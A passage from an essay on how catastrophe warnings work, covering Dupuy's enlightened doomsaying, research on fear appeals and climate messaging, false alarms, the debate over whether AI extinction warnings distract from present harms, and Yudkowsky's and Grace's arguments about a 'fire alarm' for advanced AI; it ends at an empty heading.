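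The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy quotes that remark in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Jonas's rule is for choosing which forecast to act on. Dupuy asks why people don't act even when they accept the forecast. He argues that people can know something and still not believe it, and he thinks the usual explanation, uncertainty, is mostly wrong. The world had known about global warming for more than a quarter of a century, he says, and had done little about it. He also gives an example from the writer Primo Levi, who tried to understand why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination camps. Levi cited an old German saying that things which are morally impossible cannot exist.

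To show how someone might overcome this disbelief, Dupuy retells a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that never comes, so he puts on mourning clothes and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that they have. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that after tomorrow the flood will have happened and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn them in advance. He goes home, and that evening a carpenter knocks at his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

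Dupuy thinks the parable relies on an unusual idea of time. People normally picture the future as a branching tree, where a warning describes a branch they can avoid. If they avoid it, the disaster remains something that could have happened. Dupuy says this picture matches common sense but thinks it makes the disaster feel unreal, because people can always hope to be on another branch. In what he calls "projected time", the future is as fixed as the past. People look back at the present from after the catastrophe, and they react now to a future that their own actions are bringing about. This works only if the forecast comes true when people react to it, which makes it a fixed point in the 1954 sense.

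A catastrophe that people prevent does not meet this condition, so Dupuy leaves a small chance of an accident. The image of the future should be frightening and credible enough to make people do what would prevent it, barring an accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which each side keeps the peace because war could always break out by mistake. The catastrophe is then both fated and accidental, as in the story of Oedipus, who meets his father by chance at a crossroads and kills him. Afterwards, the killing seems to have been his destiny.

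### Whether the prophecy holds up

The small chance of an accident does not make the prophecy consistent in any ordinary sense. Announcing that a catastrophe is certain means setting q at 100%, and this is correct only if R(100%) is also 100%, so that the catastrophe remains certain even after people react. If they react so well that only a 1% chance of an accident remains, the prophecy has a 1% chance of coming true. Noah could truthfully say that a 1% danger would always remain, but that is a much weaker claim than certain catastrophe.

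Dupuy can reply that an event becomes necessary only by happening, and that he is describing how the catastrophe will look afterwards. This describes tragedy well, but it makes more sense as a guide to planning if it is read as a claim about the very long run. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of breaking out by accident each year, it is 63% likely within a century and almost certain within a thousand years. If governments halved the annual risk, the chance within a century would fall to 39%. One could then believe both that the war will come eventually and that what people do now matters a great deal. But this inevitability depends on governments never reducing the risk further. If the annual risk were 1% in the first century and governments halved it every century after that, the total chance of war would never exceed about 87%.

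The prophecy may also be dishonest. Someone who tells people they are already dead, hoping this will save them, is calling their deaths inevitable when he believes they can be avoided. Dupuy defends his idea of time as useful but doesn't claim it is true. This would be a poor defence for a scientist testifying to a parliament, because her listeners expect her to say what she believes.

Noah has a better defence, because he doesn't seem to deceive anyone. The carpenter speaks of making the prophecy false, so he must have understood it as a warning. Noah is also right about what can still change, since an ark can save people even if the rain may be inevitable. His speech therefore resembles the bulletin before Hurricane Katrina more than a claim that everyone is doomed. Planners can get much of the same effect openly with a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already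 failed and explains why. The exercise makes failure vivid without requiring anyone to pretend that it is certain.

Forecasters also lose credibility when their warnings work. *False Alarms and Near Misses* describes a long-standing fear that false alarms put people in more danger by making them sceptical of later warnings, and it recommends explaining to the public why an event did not happen. A forecaster who warned that the dam would fail unless the reservoir was lowered can point to the lowered reservoir, but one who said the dam would fail whatever anyone did cannot take credit for saving it.

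Exaggerated warnings can do worse than accurate ones within a few years. In the town that responds according to R(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q, assuming for now that nobody gives up, an engineer who announces a 100% risk cuts the actual risk to 20% the first time. If people halve the weight they give her warnings after each quiet year, they hear her second "100%" as 50% and her third as 25%. The risk is then 50% in the second year, 65% in the third and about 73% in the fourth. It averages 52% over the four years, slightly worse than if she had announced the correct 50% each time and people had kept believing her. If people lost trust faster, she would do worse sooner.

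Even though extinction happens only once, a doomsayer has reason to save some credibility for later, because people don't know which warning will matter. If they did, there would be a strong argument for holding nothing back. Noah had been predicting the flood for so long that nobody took him seriously. Exaggeration can also damage other people's credibility. An engineer who exaggerates the danger at one dam makes it harder for the engineer at the next dam to be believed.

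The most serious objection is that people may believe the prophet and give up. In the table, raising the announced risk from 90% to 100% increases the resulting risk from 26% to 80%. Dupuy warns that a prophet who is too successful at making the future seem fixed may lose sight of the purpose of getting people to act together. He proposes treating the catastrophe as fated but its date as open, so that people can keep postponing it, perhaps for a very long time. Some listeners may find this motivating, as people who know that they will die still see their doctors. Others may hear only that the end is certain. A speaker cannot know in advance how many will react this way, although experiments on messages of doom give some indication.

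Doomsaying also doesn't resolve conflicting interests. A man who is convinced that the flood is coming may build a boat only for himself, or keep selling timber at a higher price. Noah doesn't face this problem because the carpenter and the roofer who join him already agree on what to build. He also has a workshop where they can start that evening.

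## What fear and fatalism do to the people who are warned

The townspeople in the earlier table stopped taking precautions once the engineer announced a risk above 90%. That threshold was invented, but many writers on catastrophe worry about the same reaction. Psychologists have studied for about seventy years whether frightening people makes them protect themselves or ignore the danger. Most of their experiments concern health, where people can often carry out the remedy alone, so applying the results to a burst dam or a superintelligence requires some care.

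### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm that will come to them if they ignore its advice. One of the most common theories of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992).

Suppose a woman who lives below the dam finds a leaflet about it in her letterbox. According to the model, she first judges the threat by asking how bad a flood would be (its severity) and how likely it is to reach her house (her susceptibility). If the threat seems small, she does nothing more. *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a study of warning labels on sweets, calls this outcome "no response".

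If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and then judges her efficacy, that is, whether an available action works and whether she can take it. She may believe one without the other. A leaflet that tells her to leave when the siren sounds will probably convince her of both. If the leaflet says only that the operator should lower the reservoir, she may believe this would work but still have nothing to do, because she cannot open the gates.

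Her response depends on that judgment. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, holds that people who face a risk are motivated to control either the danger or their fear. With high efficacy, the woman controls the danger by packing a bag and learning the route uphill, but with low efficacy she controls her fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists the usual ways of doing so, which include avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat.

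Under this model, a more frightening warning will produce more action in people who think they can do something and more avoidance in people who don't. Opinion polls can therefore mislead, because a resident who says the dam is nothing to worry about may never have thought about it, or may have found it too distressing to keep thinking about.

ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide from an American university consortium, concludes that a frightening health message can backfire if it does not explain how to reduce the risk. Calling a catastrophe inevitable goes further than omitting that explanation, because it implies that nothing can reduce the risk. If the model is right, adding such a claim to a frightening forecast is especially likely to undermine a speaker's effort to prevent the catastrophe.

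Efficacy, though, is a belief, and it may not match whether a disaster can in fact be averted. A speaker can raise efficacy by promoting a useless remedy, which calms the people who trust it without making them safer. People can also wrongly believe that a good remedy is hopeless. And if a disaster really can't be prevented or escaped, it's hard to blame anyone for thinking about it as little as possible. The model predicts how people will react but doesn't identify which reactions are mistakes.

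### Whether frightening messages work

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers it ineffective.

The largest review of the evidence, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), supports the first view. It combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment gave some people a frightening message and others a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages moved people toward the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations on average, so the typical person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

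| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message says the remedy works or is feasible | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Action needed once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Action needed repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

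The last row shows no average gain from making a moderately frightening message more frightening. But only 21 samples tested this, and the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a damaging loss. A speaker who follows Dupuy's advice and presents the catastrophe as fated is counting on the added fear to make people act more, and this comparison gives little reason to expect that.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also report that they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. People don't necessarily feel helpless when a message leaves out efficacy, so this finding may not contradict Witte's model, which predicts avoidance when efficacy is low. Smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung already know that the remedy is to stop smoking, whether or not the caption mentions it. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement therefore show what happens when a speaker omits the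 remedy, but not what happens when a speaker announces that there is none.

The experiments' topics also limit the conclusion. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, close to that in the rest, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0.02 to 0.45.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argue that most fear-appeal studies cannot test the theory. A proper test has to vary threat and efficacy separately, by giving different people a frightening or a mild message, each with a convincing or a weak remedy. It also has to measure what people do, because intentions are easier to change. Peters and colleagues found only six studies that met this standard. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, and greater efficacy changed it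 by 0.71 when the threat was high. Neither had a significant effect when the other was low. They conclude that nobody should use threatening messages without pilot studies showing that the campaign raises efficacy.

Six studies are a small basis for such a strict rule. But they are better evidence about the effect of efficacy than the second and third rows of the table, because they varied it experimentally. Those rows compare studies whose messages mentioned a remedy with studies whose messages did not, and the two groups could differ in other ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues accept that such comparisons are correlational, even though each underlying study was an experiment.

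The dispute continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters, Ruiter and others argued that no good data showed fear appeals improving behaviour. White and Albarracín (2018), the latter a co-author of the larger review, replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, evidence about behaviour is scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening appeal, and vaccination uptake was the same with both.

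Researchers still disagree about whether fear without efficacy does a little good or none. Both sides agree that efficacy helps. An older review by Witte and Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), also found the greatest changes in behaviour when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message. Either side would tell the engineer to print the evacuation route on the leaflet.

### Doom and hope about the climate

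Climate change is closer to the catastrophes at issue here, because no individual can prevent it and its worst effects may come decades later. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested ways to talk about it. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change will do, meant to arouse negative emotions.

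Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share on social media a fact about cutting food emissions. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page, up to eight.

The gloomy, frightening message raised willingness to share information about climate change, which takes a click, by 12.1% over the control group, more than any other message. It also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, a task that took several minutes of dull work. Among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it, the message lowered support for climate policy.

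That looks like the despair that critics of climate doom predict, and Vlasceanu and colleagues mention learned helplessness as a possible explanation. But people may instead have run out of patience, since the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages increased planting. That adjustment is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people were randomly assigned a message but not how long they spent on it. Decreases were also easier to detect than increases, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, the maximum.

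A correlation in the same data could badly mislead a campaigner. In every group, people who were willing to share climate information also planted more trees. A campaigner who knew only this might choose the message that produced the most sharing, hoping that planting would follow. But in the experiment, the message that increased sharing the most reduced planting. People who care about the climate probably do more of both, but frightening people did not make them care in a way that got them to do more of the tedious tree-planting task.

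An exercise on effective collective action did somewhat better on policy. It raised support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and it strengthened belief even among sceptics. Feedback on personal carbon footprints seems less useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports another tournament of this kind, in which such feedback did not change behaviour, although large environmental agencies promote it.

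Evidence about fatalism itself comes mostly from surveys. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used data from several countries and found that people who thought nothing could stop climate change were less likely to change their behaviour and less willing to pay to limit warming. Fatalism may discourage action, but the same pattern could arise if people who dislike paying find it comforting to believe that payment is useless, or if distrust of governments causes both fatalism and inaction. A survey taken once cannot separate these explanations.

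Replacing fear with hope can weaken motivation. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) reports an experiment in which people read either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of progress on carbon emissions. The optimistic account made climate change seem less risky and left readers less distressed, so it motivated them less. It also did not make them feel that their efforts would work, which was the main reason to expect hope to help.

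The result makes sense given what the good news was about. News that emissions are under control lowers people's estimate of p0, the probability of the catastrophe if they do nothing more, which gives them a reason to relax. News that a particular measure works raises their estimate of p0 − p1, the amount by which the measure reduces that probability, which gives them a reason to adopt it. A campaigner who replaces "we are doomed" with "we are winning" changes the forecast but doesn't tell people what to do.

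### Crying wolf

Fear can also wear off, as in the earlier example of the doomsayer who lost half her influence after every quiet year. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good place to look for this effect, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado followed each one. About three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). After adjusting for other differences, such as the strength of the storm, they found that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

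That harm is serious, but much smaller than the loss of half a forecaster's influence each year. The finding is also observational, and Simmons and Sutter counted casualties without observing who took shelter. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) reports a survey that fills part of that gap. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents thought the ratio was. People may pick up a habit of ignoring sirens without ever estimating how often sirens are wrong, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey missed.

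*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter, perhaps because cautious people notice warnings more. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms sometimes reduce the response to later warnings, but the effect varies from place to place and is probably modest.

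Applying that conclusion directly to warnings of extinction would be unwise. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family half an hour, and people in Oklahoma have usually seen what happens to those who don't. A halt to AI development would require far greater sacrifices, and people who have heard several warnings of extinction have never seen one come true. Both differences would tend to make people lose patience sooner. However, people know by the end of the afternoon whether the tornado they were warned about that morning came, whereas a year without disaster is little evidence against a danger predicted to arrive in ten.

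### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

With AI, many critics worry less that talk of extinction causes despair than that it draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial).

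The argument returned in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development. In an opinion column for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A milder argument, in the newsletter Arc Digital, is that existential risk deserves some attention, but that apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction for people who oppose the proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology.

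*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether such warnings distract individual readers from these harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone and politics would not vary with the topic.

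The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms too. Every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

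One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A real and sizeable distraction effect would probably have shown up again.

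So there is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about deepfakes, at least immediately afterwards. But five headlines are a much smaller dose than three years of news coverage, and the critics' argument is largely about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that cites both sides, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A parliamentary committee with ten days of hearings has to divide them between the two risks, even if its members worry about both.

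Examining executives' motives cannot settle that question. Lennard may be right that doomsaying is convenient for them, but an attempt to distract people can fail, and her own evidence suggests that it has not worked very well. Opposition to data centres grew even after AI executives signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, though it might have grown faster without the warnings. Researchers could look for the effect by counting hearings, bills and research grants devoted to present harms before and after a surge of extinction warnings, and comparing the change with that in countries where the warnings got less coverage.

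The remedy also affects how much the two concerns compete. Compulsory incident reporting would help regulators with both, but a ministry that could afford only one team of specialists would have to choose between them.

### Testing the claim of inevitability

None of these experiments isolates the effect of saying that a catastrophe is inevitable. Hoes and Gilardi compared different kinds of harm and did not vary whether anyone could prevent them. The gloomy climate message differed from the control text in subject, mood and length. The six studies that Peters and colleagues collected come closer, because they varied efficacy separately from threat, but even their low-efficacy messages offered a weak remedy.

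A direct test would hold the odds of catastrophe constant. All readers could read that an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. Half of them would also read that the chance is 5% with an international treaty and 95% without one, and that governments have an even chance of agreeing on one. The others would read that the chance is 50% whatever governments do. Both versions would present an equally large threat, so any difference in response should come from what readers believe about whether the catastrophe can be averted. With about 400 readers for each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the weaker effects in the table of fear appeals.

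The researchers should measure something that takes effort, such as writing to a member of parliament, because the climate tournament shows that a message can increase sharing while reducing the effort people put in. They should also offer readers both a way to help prevent the catastrophe and a way to prepare for it. A reader of the second version who skips the letter but asks for advice on emergency supplies has acted sensibly on what he read. If he wants neither, that would be better evidence that the message made him give up than skipping the letter alone.

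## The fire alarm as a model for warnings

Most experiments on fear present one message to one person. Outside the laboratory, people usually hear a warning with others and watch how the others react. In the debate about AI, a "fire alarm" is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable. The term comes from a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for advanced AI. He started from a psychology experiment with smoke.

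### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students in New York to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. Smoke then began to come through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through one-way glass to see whether anyone would report it, and ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had.

Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it. In eight other groups, three students who knew nothing about the experiment sat together. Someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups, though it became thick enough to make people cough.

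A group of three has three chances to raise the alarm, so the result for the groups is worse than it looks. If each student had behaved as people did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if people alone reported smoke only half the time, we would expect three or fewer of the eight groups to report it in about one in 800 such experiments.

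The students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking silly. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Their answers bear on what a fire alarm needs to provide. The students needed permission to react if they suspected a fire but kept quiet out of embarrassment, or information if the others' calm had convinced them that the smoke was steam. Latané and Darley leaned toward the view that other people's calm changes what people think they are seeing. But people are poor at reporting their own motives, and someone who doesn't want to look scared has a reason to believe that smoke is steam.

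In another experiment by the same two psychologists, students heard someone in another room having what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who thought four other people could hear it too were less likely to help than those who thought only they could hear it, and took more than three times as long. Embarrassment cannot easily explain this difference, because the others could not see what the students did. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the usual explanation that each person feels less responsible because someone else may step in. It also describes "social inhibition", the uncertainty people feel when those around them do nothing.

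Later research has mostly confirmed that people are less likely to act when others are present. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed the studies and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In one experiment reported in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those watching alone went to help, but only 6% of those watching with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with someone else went to help. A likely reason is that the large man left little doubt that the woman needed help, so people had less need to check how others were reacting.

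Most of this research concerns helping a stranger, whereas the students in the smoke experiment had their own safety to think about. A closer replication reran that experiment on film, but nobody wrote it up. Grace (2021) discusses it in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. The psychologist Dominic Abrams told her that the participants were real and that people were always slower to react when they were not alone.

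### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky argues that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings because everyone knows the others have heard it too, so nobody loses face by walking out. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since he cannot remember an alarm that turned out to mean a fire. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke get up for the alarm. He thinks their unease about the smoke, which they interpret as uncertainty about the fire, is mostly worry about what the others believe.

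He then turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. In 2017 some researchers said AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful safety work on it. Yudkowsky thought they were waiting for some unspecified later event after which everybody would know to start. He thought no such event would happen before AGI itself arrived.

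One reason is that even the people closest to an invention often cannot foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people can do, and most experts know less about the leading project than Wright and Fermi knew about theirs.

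Experts' sense that their work is difficult is no guide either, because companies pay them to work on whatever is difficult at the time. Yudkowsky estimated that one student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier. By then, researchers at the frontier had moved on to harder problems and still found their work frustrating.

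He also expected people to explain away each achievement. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. After the program AlphaGo beat a leading human player at Go, anybody could say the same about Go, though Yudkowsky himself found AlphaGo more worrying because its methods were more general. There would be many warning signs, but people could always argue about what they meant.

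Yudkowsky was unimpressed by confident forecasts that AGI was decades away, because he doubted that the forecasters had worked them out. When a panel of famous researchers agreed at a conference that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One predicted that no system would get 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Soon afterwards a new system got about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but made it look less safe.

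He found a similar weakness in a survey of 352 AI researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Another group was asked when machines could take over every occupation, and its aggregate forecast took 121 years to reach 50%. The questions are so similar that the gap is hard to defend, but it may have a more ordinary cause than he suggests. The second group had first answered questions about several particular occupations, and may have wanted their last date to come well after the others.

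Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of this shows AGI is near. His argument is about the value of waiting. If he is right, people who will act only once everybody agrees are waiting for evidence that will come too late to be useful.

### His test and the law of continued failure

Yudkowsky offers a way to test whether uncertainty is what keeps someone from acting. Someone might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that this is too uncertain to act on. The test is to imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts the chance at 50%, and that everyone agrees on the right policy for a 50% chance. If following the policy then feels very different, uncertainty about AGI was not what held the person back, because the probability has not changed.

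The weakness of this test is that it both removes the embarrassment and imagines everybody else following the policy. A company that would stop training new models if all its rivals stopped, but not alone, would fail the test without being cowardly. The test is fairer for things that are worth doing alone, such as spending a month on safety research. For those, people could simply ask whether they would do them if nobody ever found out.

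Yudkowsky also expects people to fail to act on even a fairly clear sign, which he calls the "law of continued failure". His example is a country so careless that it protects bank accounts with a nine-digit number and stores the numbers unencrypted. When thieves steal a hundred million of them, the country will not suddenly become competent, because a country able to learn from the theft would not have built such a system. He had noticed something similar among donors to his own institute. People who planned to give "next year" quite often had the same plan a year later.

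This is believable as a general tendency, but Yudkowsky supports it with anecdotes, and the institutions that did improve would be easy to forget.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a smaller harmful event that shows that a larger danger is real. If the law of continued failure had no exceptions, warning shots would achieve nothing.

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a commission criticised how NASA's managers had handled their engineers' doubts about the launch. When Columbia broke apart in 2003, investigators found that many of the old habits remained. NASA had redesigned the part that failed in 1986, but it had not learned enough to prevent a similar error about a different part.

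Thalidomide led to a better response, at least in American law. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Congress still responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that their medicines worked. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the drug industry had stalled before the scandal gave it the support it needed.

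Two cases cannot establish much, but a warning shot plausibly does more good when somebody has a remedy ready. Grace makes a related point about Hiroshima. The bombing seems like a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but she finds it unclear what "evacuating" would have meant. For Japan, it could have meant surrendering, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

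An accident that people survive is also evidence both that the danger is real and that people were able to contain it. Those who expected trouble will stress that it happened, while others will point out that it's over and that someone has fixed the fault.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepts that people hold back because they fear judgment, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem, even for fires, or that people generally need an alarm to escape.

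People often ignore alarms. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as the smoke came in, and the people who sat with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people heard an alarm and waited to be told what to do, some of them growing more and more nervous. When a person in a vest told them to leave, they left quickly. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. According to evacuation expert Ed Galea, diners who had paid for their meals could smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't certain that this explains the deaths, since the alarm may have come too late.

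Such cases also cause a logical problem for Yudkowsky's account. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one cannot make it certain that everyone considers it time to go, so the alarm does not create common knowledge in the strict sense. One can reply that people rarely need strict common knowledge, because it is usually enough for each person to think that the others will very probably leave, and to expect the others to think so too. But probability comes in degrees, and much of Grace's reply is that the help people get from alarms also comes in degrees, and from several sources.

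A fire alarm can get people out of a building by waking them or by being too loud to bear. In a dormitory, it also triggers a rule the university made in advance, which requires everyone to go outside. Students who refuse will have to argue with the campus police, so leaving doesn't make a student look timid. The official who wrote the rule wasn't being timid either, because there was no fire when he wrote it. People can do the same for themselves by saying in advance that they will leave if the alarm goes off.

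An alarm also provides evidence that doesn't depend on one person's judgment. A woman who gets up because of an alarm can point to something her friends have all heard, rather than asking them to trust her sense of smell. Grace thinks there is already plenty of evidence like this about AI risk. One example is a survey she helped run, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The figure may be a poor estimate, but a worried employee can quote it instead of describing her own unease.

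More often, she says, concern builds without any alarm. She remembers standing in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about it and moved on to other subjects, while she quietly looked for news on her phone. She suspects that they were joking to test how worried the others were. A serious answer would have made the next remark more serious, and the group might have left.

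She sees the same pattern in public life. In the 1970s a few researchers worried that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concern, and several countries brought in bans. The worry about genetic engineering that led to the Asilomar meeting also started with a few people, and some scientists opposed them until the end.

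### How one departure leads to another

A small difference can determine whether concern spreads in this way. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person acts once enough others have acted. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room. One will leave unprompted, another after seeing one person go, another after seeing two, and so on up to someone who will leave only after the other nine. Each departure prompts the next, so all ten leave.

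Suppose the woman who needed to see one person leave now needs to see two. One man walks out, nobody follows him, and the other nine people stay in the smoke, although eight of them are as willing to leave as before.

To someone watching, the nine would look complacent. Yudkowsky might say that they were waiting for an alarm. But something much weaker than an alarm could empty the room, because everyone would leave if each person were willing to go after one fewer departure. A quotable survey or a respected colleague who admits to being worried could make that difference. This supports Grace's view that partial remedies are worth having. However, the model describes a panic equally well, because it does not depend on whether there is a fire.

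Grace also points out that the experiments show that groups and individuals behave differently, but not that the groups are wrong. There was no real fire in the waiting room, and people on their own may be too quick to react. Three people who each find the smoke only slightly suspicious also have more information between them than any one of them has alone.

How much a neighbour's calm should reassure you depends on whether she would show alarm if she felt it. Suppose you think a fire is as likely as not. Suppose also that people who speak freely look alarmed 80% of the time if there is a fire and 10% of the time if there isn't. If you have two such neighbours and both look calm, you should lower your estimate to about 5%. But if people hide their worry, they might look alarmed only 10% of the time in a fire and 5% of the time otherwise. Two calm neighbours should then lower your estimate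 only to 47%. (Both results assume that the neighbours make up their minds separately.)

Groups can therefore be better judges than individuals, as Grace suggests, if their members speak freely. A group with pluralistic ignorance may treat a risk as 5% likely when the evidence supports 47%. Grace recommends breaking large meetings into small groups and letting people discuss a risk with one other person first, which should make the group's calm more informative about the risk.

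She is not sure that fear of looking scared is the main difficulty. She thinks she would find it almost as hard to walk out of a quiet room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. Leaving may feel like trying to lead the others, and it is painful when nobody follows. She calls anyone held back by other people's presence "groupstruck", whatever the reason. If this broader explanation is right, making fear respectable would solve only part of the problem.

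She advises people to read the evidence, allow for a bias toward nonchalance, and decide for themselves when it is strong enough to act on. They should not rush into action merely because there will never be an alarm. This fits the cost-loss rule, under which other people's approval matters only if it affects what an action costs or achieves.

In practice, Grace and Yudkowsky differ less than they seem to, since Yudkowsky also tells people to stop waiting for approval. They disagree mostly about how the evidence will develop. Grace expects it to keep changing, so that a person can choose a sensible moment to act. Yudkowsky expected it to stay about as unclear as it was in 2017 until very near the end, so a person who is going to act would gain little by waiting.

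### Building an alarm

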